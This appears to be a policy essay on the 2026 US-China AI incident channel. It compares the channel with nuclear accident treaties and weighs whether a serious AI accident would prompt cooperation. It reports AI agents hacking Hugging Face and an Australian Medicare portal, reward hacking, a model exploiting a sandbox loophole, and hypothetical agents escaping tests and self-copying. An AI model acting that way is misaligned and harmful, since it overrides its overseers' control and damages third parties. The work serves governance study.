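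Chinese officials have been both dismissive and concerned. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, a Bloomberg opinion column of 1 October, that Beijing had dismissed some of the warnings as "fearmongering" and saw calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. Yet in September China released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which refers to a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and calls for vigilance about whether it could escape human control. President Xi Jinping has also said AI must remain under human control.

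A government can worry about AI in general and still suspect its rival's motives for proposing a slowdown. The framework is evidence that Chinese officials take the danger seriously, but as Thorbecke describes it, it does not say that China's own companies have lost control of anything. China also published it in English, so it was partly meant for foreigners. Officials may have begun revising it before July.

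Chinese developers have had warnings of their own. Thorbecke cites a finding by the American company Frontier Security that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese firm Moonshot AI, exploited a loophole in its sandbox during cybersecurity testing. A paper co-written by the founder of DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, warned that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". The Kimi K3 case could serve as a domestic near miss for China, but Beijing could easily discount it because it involved no known victim and the report came from an American company while American officials were accusing Moonshot of stealing Anthropic's technology.

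Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, offered another reason why China might not have learned much yet. He wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that American companies were debating, and suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up until they could "also feel the risks". Thorbecke objects that Chinese models are only months behind and that China is investing heavily in agents. In Xu's argument, the American accidents are a sign of how far ahead the United States is, and so a reason to catch up rather than a warning.

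## From AI incidents to a US-China incident channel

In September 2026, two months after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, the United States and China agreed to set up a direct line for reporting AI incidents. Of the arrangements made since that summer's accidents, this one comes closest to an obligation shared by the two rivals. The accidents may not have led to the agreement, despite the timing. The two governments had started talking about AI before July, and their published agreement on the channel is one sentence long.

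### From Beijing to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi discussed AI when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the two countries agreed there to start new talks on AI safety. But Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the leaders discussed a dialogue but did not formalise it.

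Either way, the idea predates the Hugging Face break-in by about two months. Chow's article appeared on 11 July, five days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. In it, former American officials argued that talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

The proposal for an alert system came later, on 20 September, when the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented this as a way to communicate, not as a treaty, and that China did not immediately say whether it accepted.

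Xi arrived in Washington three days later for a state visit. On 25 September, as the visit ended, analysts Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, noted in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (2026) that the leaders had finished without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House announced the channel in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit, and China confirmed it on 26 September.

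In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the wider dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump then told NBC they had agreed it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but "didn't get into the definition". The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither the guardrails nor the incident channel, so the "minimum guardrails" rest on Trump's description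 of the conversation. On AI, Xinhua reports only Xi's view that the two countries should coordinate against its safety risks and keep the technology under human control.

The next day Bessent described a more specific understanding that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account does not mention that either. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that a week later neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

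### One sentence compared with a treaty

The two governments published almost identical wording about the channel, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. In the American one, the countries agreed "to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese version uses "AI" instead. Neither version defines an incident or commits anyone to reporting one. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted at the time that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

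Comparing the channel with the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents shows how much the two governments have left open.

| Question | 1986 nuclear convention | AI incident channel |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a duty to report? | Yes, in a treaty | A promise to set up a channel, with no published duty to use it |
| What triggers a report? | A release that has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for safety there | "AI incidents", undefined |
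| How soon? | "Forthwith" | No published deadline |
| Who receives it? | The IAEA and the countries at risk | The other government |
| What must it contain? | What happened, when and where, then cause, size and likely course | No published list |
| Must the state answer questions? | Yes, as far as reasonably practicable | No published rule |
| Who is on duty? | A contact point open day and night | No published contact point |
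| Does it cover private and military operators? | Yes, but reports on weapons accidents are voluntary | Neither side has said |
| What if the parties disagree? | Consultation, then arbitration or a court, unless a state has opted out | No published procedure |

The comparison is a little unfair, because the experts who drafted the 1986 treaty had four weeks and a set of guidelines to copy from, while the American and Chinese negotiators had five days between the proposal and the announcement. The two countries could still write detailed rules. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing whom Lim and Kok interviewed, would start with named contact points, a shared way of classifying incidents and emergency procedures.

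The threshold for reporting an incident matters most. Bessent's original proposal covered incidents that threaten national security, the published agreement covers "AI incidents" in general, and in November Bessent spoke of "serious" ones. The United States could have kept quiet about the Hugging Face break-in under the original proposal, because the harm was small and the victim was American, but would presumably have had to report it under the published agreement. A high threshold would repeat the weakness of the nuclear treaty and the American state laws on AI, which exclude the near misses that others could learn most from.

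It is also unclear who would answer a call. Economic and trade officials negotiated the channel, but an AI agent loose in a foreign network is a problem for cybersecurity agencies and perhaps the armed forces. The two militaries plan a separate memorandum on crisis communication, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Neither government has explained how the memorandum and the channel would work together.

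The channel also depends on companies, which have no announced role in it. A government can't warn anyone about an incident it hasn't heard of. OpenAI had no legal duty to report the July break-in, and it kept quiet for weeks about its agents' posts on a German wiki. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear plants had to report significant events to their regulator immediately, so by 1986 the United States already had a way to learn of accidents it might need to report abroad. The United States and China have agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, but the United States still lacks most of the domestic reporting system it would need to learn of them.

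### Calls that nobody answered

Earlier direct lines between the United States and China worked badly. The two presidents had one from 1998. In May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States said it had hit the wrong building, but as Lim and Kok recall, its officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

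In April 2001 an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan, and the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach someone in authority. In 2008 the two defence ministries agreed to set up their own telephone link. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina in February 2023, the American defence secretary asked for a call, and the Chinese defence minister declined.

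Chinese officials may have avoided these calls because they did not want to speak before their leaders had settled on a position. Some Chinese strategists also object to crisis lines in principle, since a reliable way to explain an incident might encourage American ships and aircraft to take more risks near China. Both reasons would still apply if the incident involved AI. But in an AI accident, the country at fault would usually call to give a warning, and the other side could benefit just by listening.

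The Belgrade embassy bombing raises a harder problem, because the Chinese government heard the American explanation and did not believe it. The same could easily happen with AI. Suppose an American company's agent escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese electricity company's network. The intrusion would look much like an attack by an American intelligence agency to the Chinese engineers who found it. The two countries spy on each other's networks all the time, so a claim that this intrusion was unintended would sound like a convenient excuse.

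The earlier condition for reporting an accidental nuclear explosion, a × N × r > E, applies here too. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance (a) that the rival mistakes the accident for an attack and retaliates, causing a loss of 10,000 units (N), which might represent a round of damaging cyberattacks rather than a nuclear war. Suppose also that admitting the accident does 100 units of harm (E). If the message halves the chance of retaliation (r = 0.5), it prevents 250 units of expected harm, and the admission is justified. If the rival mostly disbelieves the message and r falls to a tenth, it prevents only 50 units, and the government does better to say nothing.

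Radar could not confirm a message about an AI accident, so the sender would probably have to supply evidence the other side could check, such as the agent's records or the addresses it was using. The more convincing the evidence, the more the sender would risk revealing about how its models and defences work.

Regular contact might help with some of this. Kelly and colleagues argue that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before their first AI crisis. American and Soviet naval officers formed such a habit under the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea. Experts who already know each other from the AI dialogue could better judge whether a midnight message was plausible.

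But both countries also have to want to use the line. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore who spoke to Lim and Kok, thought the two countries could easily set it up but questioned whether they would use it effectively.

### The breach that Australia heard about late

A working channel would have to inform governments of AI incidents faster than Australia's government learned of one in 2026. In June, one of OpenAI's agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and by November the government was planning tougher rules for AI.

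This American domestic accident caused transboundary harm, and the affected country waited about three months for a warning. OpenAI may not have known about the breach for some of that time, since it found many of its incidents only when it searched old records. If so, its fault during that period would be failing to notice the breach rather than hiding it, and a duty to report promptly would have helped little without better monitoring.

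Swedish scientists could work out for themselves where Chernobyl's fallout had come from. But a victim may not notice an intrusion by an AI agent, and one that does may not be able to tell whose agent it was, as Hugging Face found in July. Countries hit by a foreign AI accident therefore depend even more than Chernobyl's neighbours did on the company or government at fault to tell them what happened.

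A rule modelled on the nuclear convention might have covered the Medicare breach, since its effects crossed a border. The United States could have argued, though, that those effects weren't significant. The new channel connects only Washington and Beijing, so it wouldn't have covered the breach. The United States has publicly agreed to set up an alert line with China, its main rival, while Australia, a close ally, learned of the breach in its own health system months late.

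### How much the July incident contributed

The timing is some evidence that the Hugging Face incident led to the channel. The leaders had discussed a dialogue in May, but the published accounts of that visit do not mention an alert system. The American proposal for one appeared two months after the incident. Lim and Kok also report that such incidents had made calls for safety tests and common standards more urgent. The incident may have influenced what the two sides agreed on, even if they would have held the talks without it.

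But officials gave other reasons. In the remarks reporters quoted from September and November, Bessent spoke of transparency between the two leading AI powers, shared risks and the danger of misunderstanding, but did not mention OpenAI's agents or suggest that American companies had lost control of anything. Chinese officials spoke of keeping AI under human control, but in the published statements on the talks they did not tie this to any incident. By contrast, the Soviet and American officials who had lost confidence after nuclear accidents described specifically what had gone wrong in their own systems.

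Fear of the other side's AI is at least as good an explanation. According to Stanciuc, Nikkei reported before the September talks that the Americans planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents, and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. On 8 September three American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on a large scale, which China denied. In November Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to stay ahead. Such attacks are not accidents, and if American officials mainly have them in mind, they may want the channel as much for complaining about China as for admitting incidents of their own.

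Trade also gave both governments a reason to announce something. The same negotiators were working on tariff cuts covering about $30 billion of goods on each side and on extending a truce in their trade war. Xinhua's official list of results put the AI channel seventh of eight, between cooperation against drug trafficking and the arrival of two giant pandas in Atlanta. Analysts saw no major breakthrough at the summit, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), and a promise to keep in touch about AI was a cheap way to add to the list. (The analysts also thought that working groups and crisis mechanisms could make the relationship more stable, so a cheap promise need not be an empty one.)

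However, the United States would probably have to make more of the early calls, because American models are more advanced than Chinese ones and American companies have disclosed most of the known incidents. It proposed the channel anyway, which might mean that some officials took the danger of an American accident seriously. But they may simply have expected to decide for themselves which incidents to report.

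Most likely, the talks would have gone ahead without the July incident, and the incident made an alert system a more obvious thing to propose. It is much harder to argue that the incident led to the channel by reducing the American government's confidence. As with the 1986 notification treaty, a confident government risks little by promising to disclose accidents it does not expect to have. It risks even less here because nobody has yet written down what either side must disclose.

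### Guardrails and chips

Trump's own statements that week suggest little doubt. On 22 September he told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. According to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, he wrote two days later that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!" His Treasury secretary had proposed the alert system four days earlier. In Shenzhen, on the day he spoke of minimum guardrails, Trump also said he opposed strong regulations that would "control and suppress" AI.

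These positions are mostly compatible. A government that believes its companies can control their models would refuse limits on them but still want to know what its rival's models are doing.

The United States also did not relax its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China, although getting them relaxed was one of Xi's main aims. Greer said the September talks had excluded these controls. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened them, including for data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new restrictions among the threats to the improved relationship.

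Intense rivals can share an alert line, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. But US chip controls may make China less willing to give detailed warnings, since an honest account of an accident could reveal how far its models had advanced and which chips it had used to train them.

### What other countries and companies proposed

On 23 September, while Xi was on his way to Washington, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked the United Nations Security Council for shared rules on AI. Roytburg reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted governments to begin with agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then develop ways to verify one another's promises, and finally create a global alert system. The American proposal to China skipped to the alert system, which would cover only the two countries and include no verification.

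OpenAI's Sam Altman called for fast, shared reporting of incidents and said that his company had slowed its development before and would do so again. The head of Hugging Face, Clement Delangue, warned the council against letting a few companies and countries control powerful AI.

Pakistan's foreign minister also wanted humans to keep control of AI, but warned that countries must not use safety as a reason to deny others the technology. Pakistan belongs to the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 countries and no major Western democracies. Pakistan's objection resembles the one many governments made to foreign inspection of their reactors, except that Pakistan fears never getting the technology, while those governments feared having to limit it.

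On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Neither the United States nor China signed. On 23 November, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera.

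The Paris Call includes companies that would be the first to learn of an accident, but neither of the two governments setting up the incident channel. If OpenAI discovered one of its agents in a Chinese network, its promise to share an alert would apply, but no published rule would require it to tell the US government in time for US officials to call their Chinese counterparts.

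## Whether a more serious AI accident would bring states together

The AI incidents of 2026 did little lasting harm, and the United States and China have agreed only to set up a channel for reporting such incidents. Many people who want stronger agreements think governments will accept them only after a much worse incident.

In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, recalls the chief executive of an AI company telling him that no company could leave the race on its own. The executive thought that only governments could stop it, and that they wouldn't do so without "a Chernobyl-scale disaster". NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* quotes Russell on a chief executive who considered such a disaster the best case because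 it would get governments to regulate.

A company that pauses loses customers to its rivals, and a government that restrains its companies fears that another country will take the lead. Years of expert warnings have barely changed those incentives. A disaster might change them, because leaders who did nothing afterwards would face an angry public.

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible, expects an AI "Chernobyl" by the end of 2027. *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout" Caused by AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he imagines an attack on energy systems that causes a massive brownout. He thinks it would make world leaders other than Trump "sit up and take notice". He has in mind both AI acting on its own and AI directed by malicious people. Governments would probably draw different lessons from the two, since an attack by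 criminals gives a country little reason to doubt its own AI companies.

Russell's evidence is second-hand, and a chief executive who believes only governments can stop the race has an excuse to continue it. Governments have also acted without a disaster. In June 2026, weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from public use, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* explains that officials believed someone had found a way around the safeguards of one model, Fable 5. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and that models already on the market posed the same risk.

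Fear of a weakness was therefore enough for a government to restrict one of its own companies. But the order also cut off foreign governments, including close allies that relied on Anthropic's models, so it did nothing to increase cooperation between states. The chief executives Russell quotes were also talking about regulation, and after Three Mile Island the United States regulated nuclear power heavily without signing a treaty.

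### Whether more harm means more attention

A more harmful accident may not get more attention. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, compares the Hugging Face break-in with earlier cases that officials largely ignored. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records, including those of domestic violence victims. The attack did far more harm than the Hugging Face break-in but drew little reaction in Washington.

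After the Hugging Face break-in, by contrast, leaders of a congressional cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI's chief executive for a briefing, and 15 Republican state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. The essay attributes the difference partly to who publicised each incident. OpenAI itself stressed that its incident mattered, while small security firms publicised the Mexican case. Anthropic's description of an earlier escape by one of its models was deep inside a 244-page document.

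That explanation is plausible, but the cases differ in other ways. The Mexican victims were foreigners to American officials, and a human directed the attack. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, called the July incident the first cyberattack that AI had conceived, designed and carried out. A security company had reported a fully automated ransomware attacker three weeks earlier, but hardly anyone outside the field had heard of it.

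### A crisis as a narrow opening

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, written for the British think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) make a more careful case that a crisis could help. They expect a shock not to make leaders wiser but to shorten deadlines, weaken people who would normally block a decision and make coordination look useful, until attention moves elsewhere.

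Their best example is the financial crisis of 2007–08. It began with American mortgages, but soon banks were failing and credit was drying up in all the major economies. Governments created the Financial Stability Board to watch for dangers to the world's financial system. They also agreed on Basel III, whose rules include how much capital banks must hold against losses. Wilkinson and colleagues say governments cooperated because the harm hit every major economy at once, experts understood its cause, institutions already existed, and governments had emergency powers.

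The financial crisis was also a domestic accident that lowered American confidence. In October 2008 Alan Greenspan, who had run the American central bank for 18 years, told Congress that he had found a flaw in his belief that banks' self-interest would protect them. Still, Basel III, the set of international bank standards that followed, has no legal force until each country writes it into its own rules. Bank regulators had also been meeting in Basel since the 1970s, while AI regulators have no such history of working together.

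The other two crises in the study led to much less international cooperation. In May 2017 WannaCry, malicious software that locked victims' files and displayed a ransom demand, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganised its response to cyber emergencies, but new international rules were minimal because no international body had the authority or a plan. COVID-19 did far more damage, but governments quarrelled over its origin and competed for vaccines.

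Only one of the three crises led to strong international rules, and governments had more to build on in that case than in the others. This is better evidence for preparing in advance than for expecting a crisis to produce such rules.

### Five conditions for an agreement

Comparisons of past disasters suggest that five conditions make an international agreement more likely: an institution already exists that can bring governments together and draft a text, people can tell what caused the harm, the harm crosses borders, the main governments' interests are compatible, and someone has a workable solution ready.

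Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at an American company, spreads through software that electricity companies use, and cuts off power in parts of Mexico, Germany and Japan for a week. Nobody ordered it to do this. The table compares this accident with four real ones.

| Condition | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Fukushima | Sverdlovsk | AI blackout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing institution | Yes, the IAEA | Yes, the IAEA | Yes, the IAEA | No inspectorate | Weak |
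| Clear attribution | Yes | Yes, within days | Yes | Disputed for 13 years | Only if the company's records survive and others believe them |
| Transboundary harm | Almost none | Severe | Slight | None known | Severe |
| Political alignment | Little interest in a treaty | Enough for modest duties | No, on binding standards | No | Doubtful |
| Ready solution | For plants, but not for a treaty | Yes, the IAEA guidelines | Partly, but the Swiss proposal came in 2013 | No | Drafts, but no agreed text |
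| Result | No treaty | Two treaties in five months | Voluntary plan, then a declaration | Years of denial | Unknown |

The AI blackout clearly meets only one of the conditions. Governments could help meet two others beforehand by building an institution and agreeing on a draft. Political alignment would depend heavily on where the blackout happened. A blackout in both China and the United States would give each country a reason to fear a repeat, but if it hit only China, the Chinese government might suspect an attack.

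The table is weaker evidence than it looks. It contains four real accidents and one clear success, and people chose these cases because they were famous, already knowing how each had ended. If we check ten irrelevant features of the four accidents, each as likely to be present as absent, the chance that at least one matches the pattern of success and failure perfectly is 1 − (15/16)^10, or about 48 per cent. Political alignment is also hard to separate from the result, since we judge whether governments were willing to agree partly by whether they did.

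The sinking of the British liner Titanic is a fairer test because it was not used to draw up the list. The ship sank in April 1912 with lifeboats for only about half the people on board, as British rules allowed. In January 1914 a conference in London adopted a treaty that required enough lifeboats for everyone and a constant radio watch on large passenger ships, though the First World War prevented it from taking effect as planned. Four of the five conditions roughly held, but there was no permanent international body for ship safety. The case therefore supports most of the list but suggests that governments can do without such a body if one of them is willing to call a conference.

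### How a disaster could speed up the race

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that governments would learn the right lesson from a serious AI accident. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligent system would not make a clumsy mistake that people could survive and study. Any disaster people survived would therefore come from a weaker system, and companies could blame its weakness. If terrorists tricked a model into helping them make a deadly germ, for example, companies might say that a smarter model would have seen through the trick, and that the world now urgently needed AI to defend against pandemics.

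Some commentators already make a milder version of this argument. Williamson, a technology consultant, warns that harmful incidents could lead to rushed restrictions that "tie the hands of defenders". This concern is sometimes justified, since safety filters blocked Hugging Face's own investigators in July.

The earlier treaty calculation shows how a government could become more afraid but less willing to sign. In that example, a disaster would mean a loss of 1,000 units, an agreement would halve the risk, and signing would mean a loss of 20. Suppose the blackout raises the government's estimate of the risk from 1 to 5 per cent. The agreement is now worth 25 units, so the government should sign. But suppose the blackout also convinces its generals that such agents would make powerful weapons. If a lead over a rival then seems more valuable, and the loss from signing rises to 40, the government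 will refuse unless it puts the risk above 8 per cent.

Yudkowsky and Soares also point to COVID-19, which did not lead the world to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though many experts thought the virus might have leaked from a laboratory. That is mostly right, although the United States paused its funding for such work in 2025. They accept that a small disaster could have a large effect if officials were ready to use it. Their example is the American invasion of Iraq after the attacks of September 2001. Some officials had wanted to invade before the attacks, and the invasion had little to do with the attackers.

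After Chernobyl, Western governments blamed a peculiar Soviet reactor and kept building their own, yet they signed two treaties within months. Governments can misread an accident and still accept a modest agreement. But Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt to the development of superintelligence, which would require governments to doubt their own companies as well as their rivals'.

### How AI accidents differ from reactor accidents

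Neighbouring countries can measure the fallout from a reactor accident for themselves, but most of the evidence of an AI accident may be on the company's own computers. Saunders points out in *AIPolitics 25* that Hugging Face had not identified its attacker when OpenAI confessed, so OpenAI could in principle have kept quiet. Even a confession may not persuade everyone. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) mentions cynics who accused OpenAI of crying wolf. Attribution is even harder if the agent runs on a model that anyone can download, because there may be no company with records to examine.

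Software faults also look easy to repair. A company can retrain a model within weeks and announce that the problem has gone, whereas rebuilding a type of reactor takes years. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast such repairs with NASA's response to the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts in 1967. Engineers traced the fire to a probable cause, worn wiring near a leaking coolant pipe, and redesigned the spacecraft. They argue that AI developers train a model until bad behaviour becomes rare without finding out what caused it. This contrast is overstated, because OpenAI did identify several causes of the July break-in, including rewards for cheating. But a government that accepts a quick repair as proof of control will hardly change its estimate of the next risk.

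Continuing to develop AI after an accident is also more tempting than continuing with nuclear power. Italy and Germany could replace nuclear power with other sources of electricity, but leaders who expect advanced AI to bring a lasting military and economic advantage see no substitute for it.

The most serious difference from a reactor accident is that the first severe AI failure might be irreversible. Chernobyl's neighbours had time to negotiate because the failure could not spread to other power stations. If an AI system escaped by copying itself elsewhere and people could not regain control, no inquiry or treaty could follow. This possibility makes waiting for a disaster much riskier than it was with reactors. It also gives rivals a shared interest in prevention, because leaders in Washington and Beijing would both lose power, and perhaps their lives.

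Several other features of AI could make cooperation easier:

- A company that keeps full records can show investigators what an agent wrote and did at each step, and can run the same model again to see whether it repeats the failure.
- Near misses are common, so governments could learn from many cases without waiting for anyone to die.
- Companies around the world rely on a few models, so one fault could harm several powers at once, as bank failures did in 2008.
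- Telling a rival how to detect and block an escaped agent may cost little, and helps both sides if the agent is attacking both.

Investigating failures and learning from near misses depend on companies keeping and sharing good records. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, reported that technical expertise was concentrated in a few companies and that voluntary sharing with the US government would probably not be enough as transparency became more costly.

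### Acting on evidence, as with the ozone layer

Some people who work on AI safety think no disaster is necessary. They point out that public concern has grown quickly in 2026. They also argue that AI differs from the usual examples because a single failure could kill everyone, including politicians, and that once politicians understood this, they would treat the danger as seriously as a war. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly predicts that leaders who expected to die would sincerely keep to a treaty and help enforce it.

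Nuclear weapons are a worrying precedent. Governments understood how destructive the bomb would be before anyone had tested one, and they responded by racing to build it. After 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted disarmament but could not agree on terms. An uncontrollable AI would threaten its makers more directly than a bomb does, so leaders might behave differently, but they would still need a way to check that their rivals had stopped developing it.

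The ozone treaty is more encouraging. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Industry resisted new rules for years. In March 1985 governments signed a framework treaty that required no cuts. Two months later, British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. In September 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, although scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole. Governments later tightened the agreement and have now phased out about 98 per cent of the substances it covers.

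The Antarctic ozone hole was a shock, but it was a scientific discovery rather than an accident. Much of the groundwork for an agreement already existed. The United Nations Environment Programme had brought governments together, and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had dropped its opposition because it expected to sell substitutes. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. American officials calculated that the benefits to the country of fewer skin cancers would far exceed the cost of replacing CFCs.

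In the ozone case, nobody had to admit to losing control of the technology, because the refrigerators had worked as their makers intended. Governments only had to accept a claim about chemistry, which scientists anywhere could test. An AI agreement would require them to accept a disputed forecast, and perhaps to doubt their own companies and security agencies. Scientists from over 30 countries contribute to the International AI Safety Report, which could help governments agree on the facts. But the ozone case gives little reason to think that scientific agreement alone would make rivals give up a technology they prize.

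### Reports, exercises and investigations

Near-miss reports are probably the easiest way to learn before a disaster. American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes identifying details, and the aviation regulator normally waives penalties for unintentional violations. AI companies could similarly report model escapes and disabled safeguards to a neutral body. Governments could then exchange a summary of each failure without revealing how the models work. An unflattering comparison with other countries might make a confident government examine its own companies more closely.

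Companies have their own reason to take part. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, calls them "hostages of one another" because one firm's accident could discredit them all, and recommends the nuclear industry's self-regulation as a model. But American reactor owners had a stronger incentive, because the law made them share the cost of one another's accidents. AI companies have no comparable arrangement, so they might report only their harmless cases.

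Joint exercises would test whether a communication channel works. American and Chinese officials could rehearse the discovery of an American AI agent in a Chinese electricity network and see who answered the call, how long a warning took and what evidence the other side believed. They could do this without revealing secrets about their models. An exercise can expose poor communication, but it is unlikely to make either side doubt its own companies, because officials will probably avoid scenarios that embarrass them.

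Independent investigation could do more, and aviation again provides a model. Under international rules, the country where an airliner crashes leads the inquiry, and the country that designed the aircraft may take part. When a Boeing 737 crashed in southern China in March 2022, American investigators joined the Chinese inquiry and helped recover data from the flight recorders, despite poor relations between the two governments. But three years later China had still not published a final report, so access for foreign experts doesn't guarantee that the public will learn the cause.

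Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting agreements before a crisis, with clauses that governments can adopt separately. Governments had a full draft of the amendment that added HFCs, gases that replaced CFCs, to the ozone treaty years before they adopted it in 2016, for example. Wilkinson and colleagues also suggest agreeing in advance on "red lines", events that would automatically trigger a response. These would also help with overconfidence, because a government that had written down which failures would change its mind would find it harder to dismiss each one as a special case.

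### The ethics of hoping for an accident

Some campaigners openly hope for a warning shot, and a simple calculation can seem to support them. If AI might kill all eight billion people, a disaster that killed 10,000 would save lives on average as long as it lowered the probability of that outcome by more than one in 800,000. Almost anyone who takes the larger danger seriously could believe that a disaster would lower it by that much.

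The calculation assumes that the disaster would reduce the risk of extinction. Rivals might instead blame each other, rush to build military AI or go to war, and even a tiny increase in the risk would reverse the result. Nobody can choose the size of the accident. The people who died would not have agreed to be a lesson for others, and many might have lived in countries with no influence over how companies build AI.

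Believing that a small disaster would be less bad than a large one is different from wanting one or letting one happen. The practical danger is that people might let one happen. An engineer who hopes for a wake-up call might take less care to report a flaw in a power grid, and a campaigner might oppose a repair because it would make the public feel safe. Hospitals prepare for plane crashes without wanting or causing them. People who want an AI agreement can similarly have a draft ready for the day after an accident while doing everything they can to prevent it.
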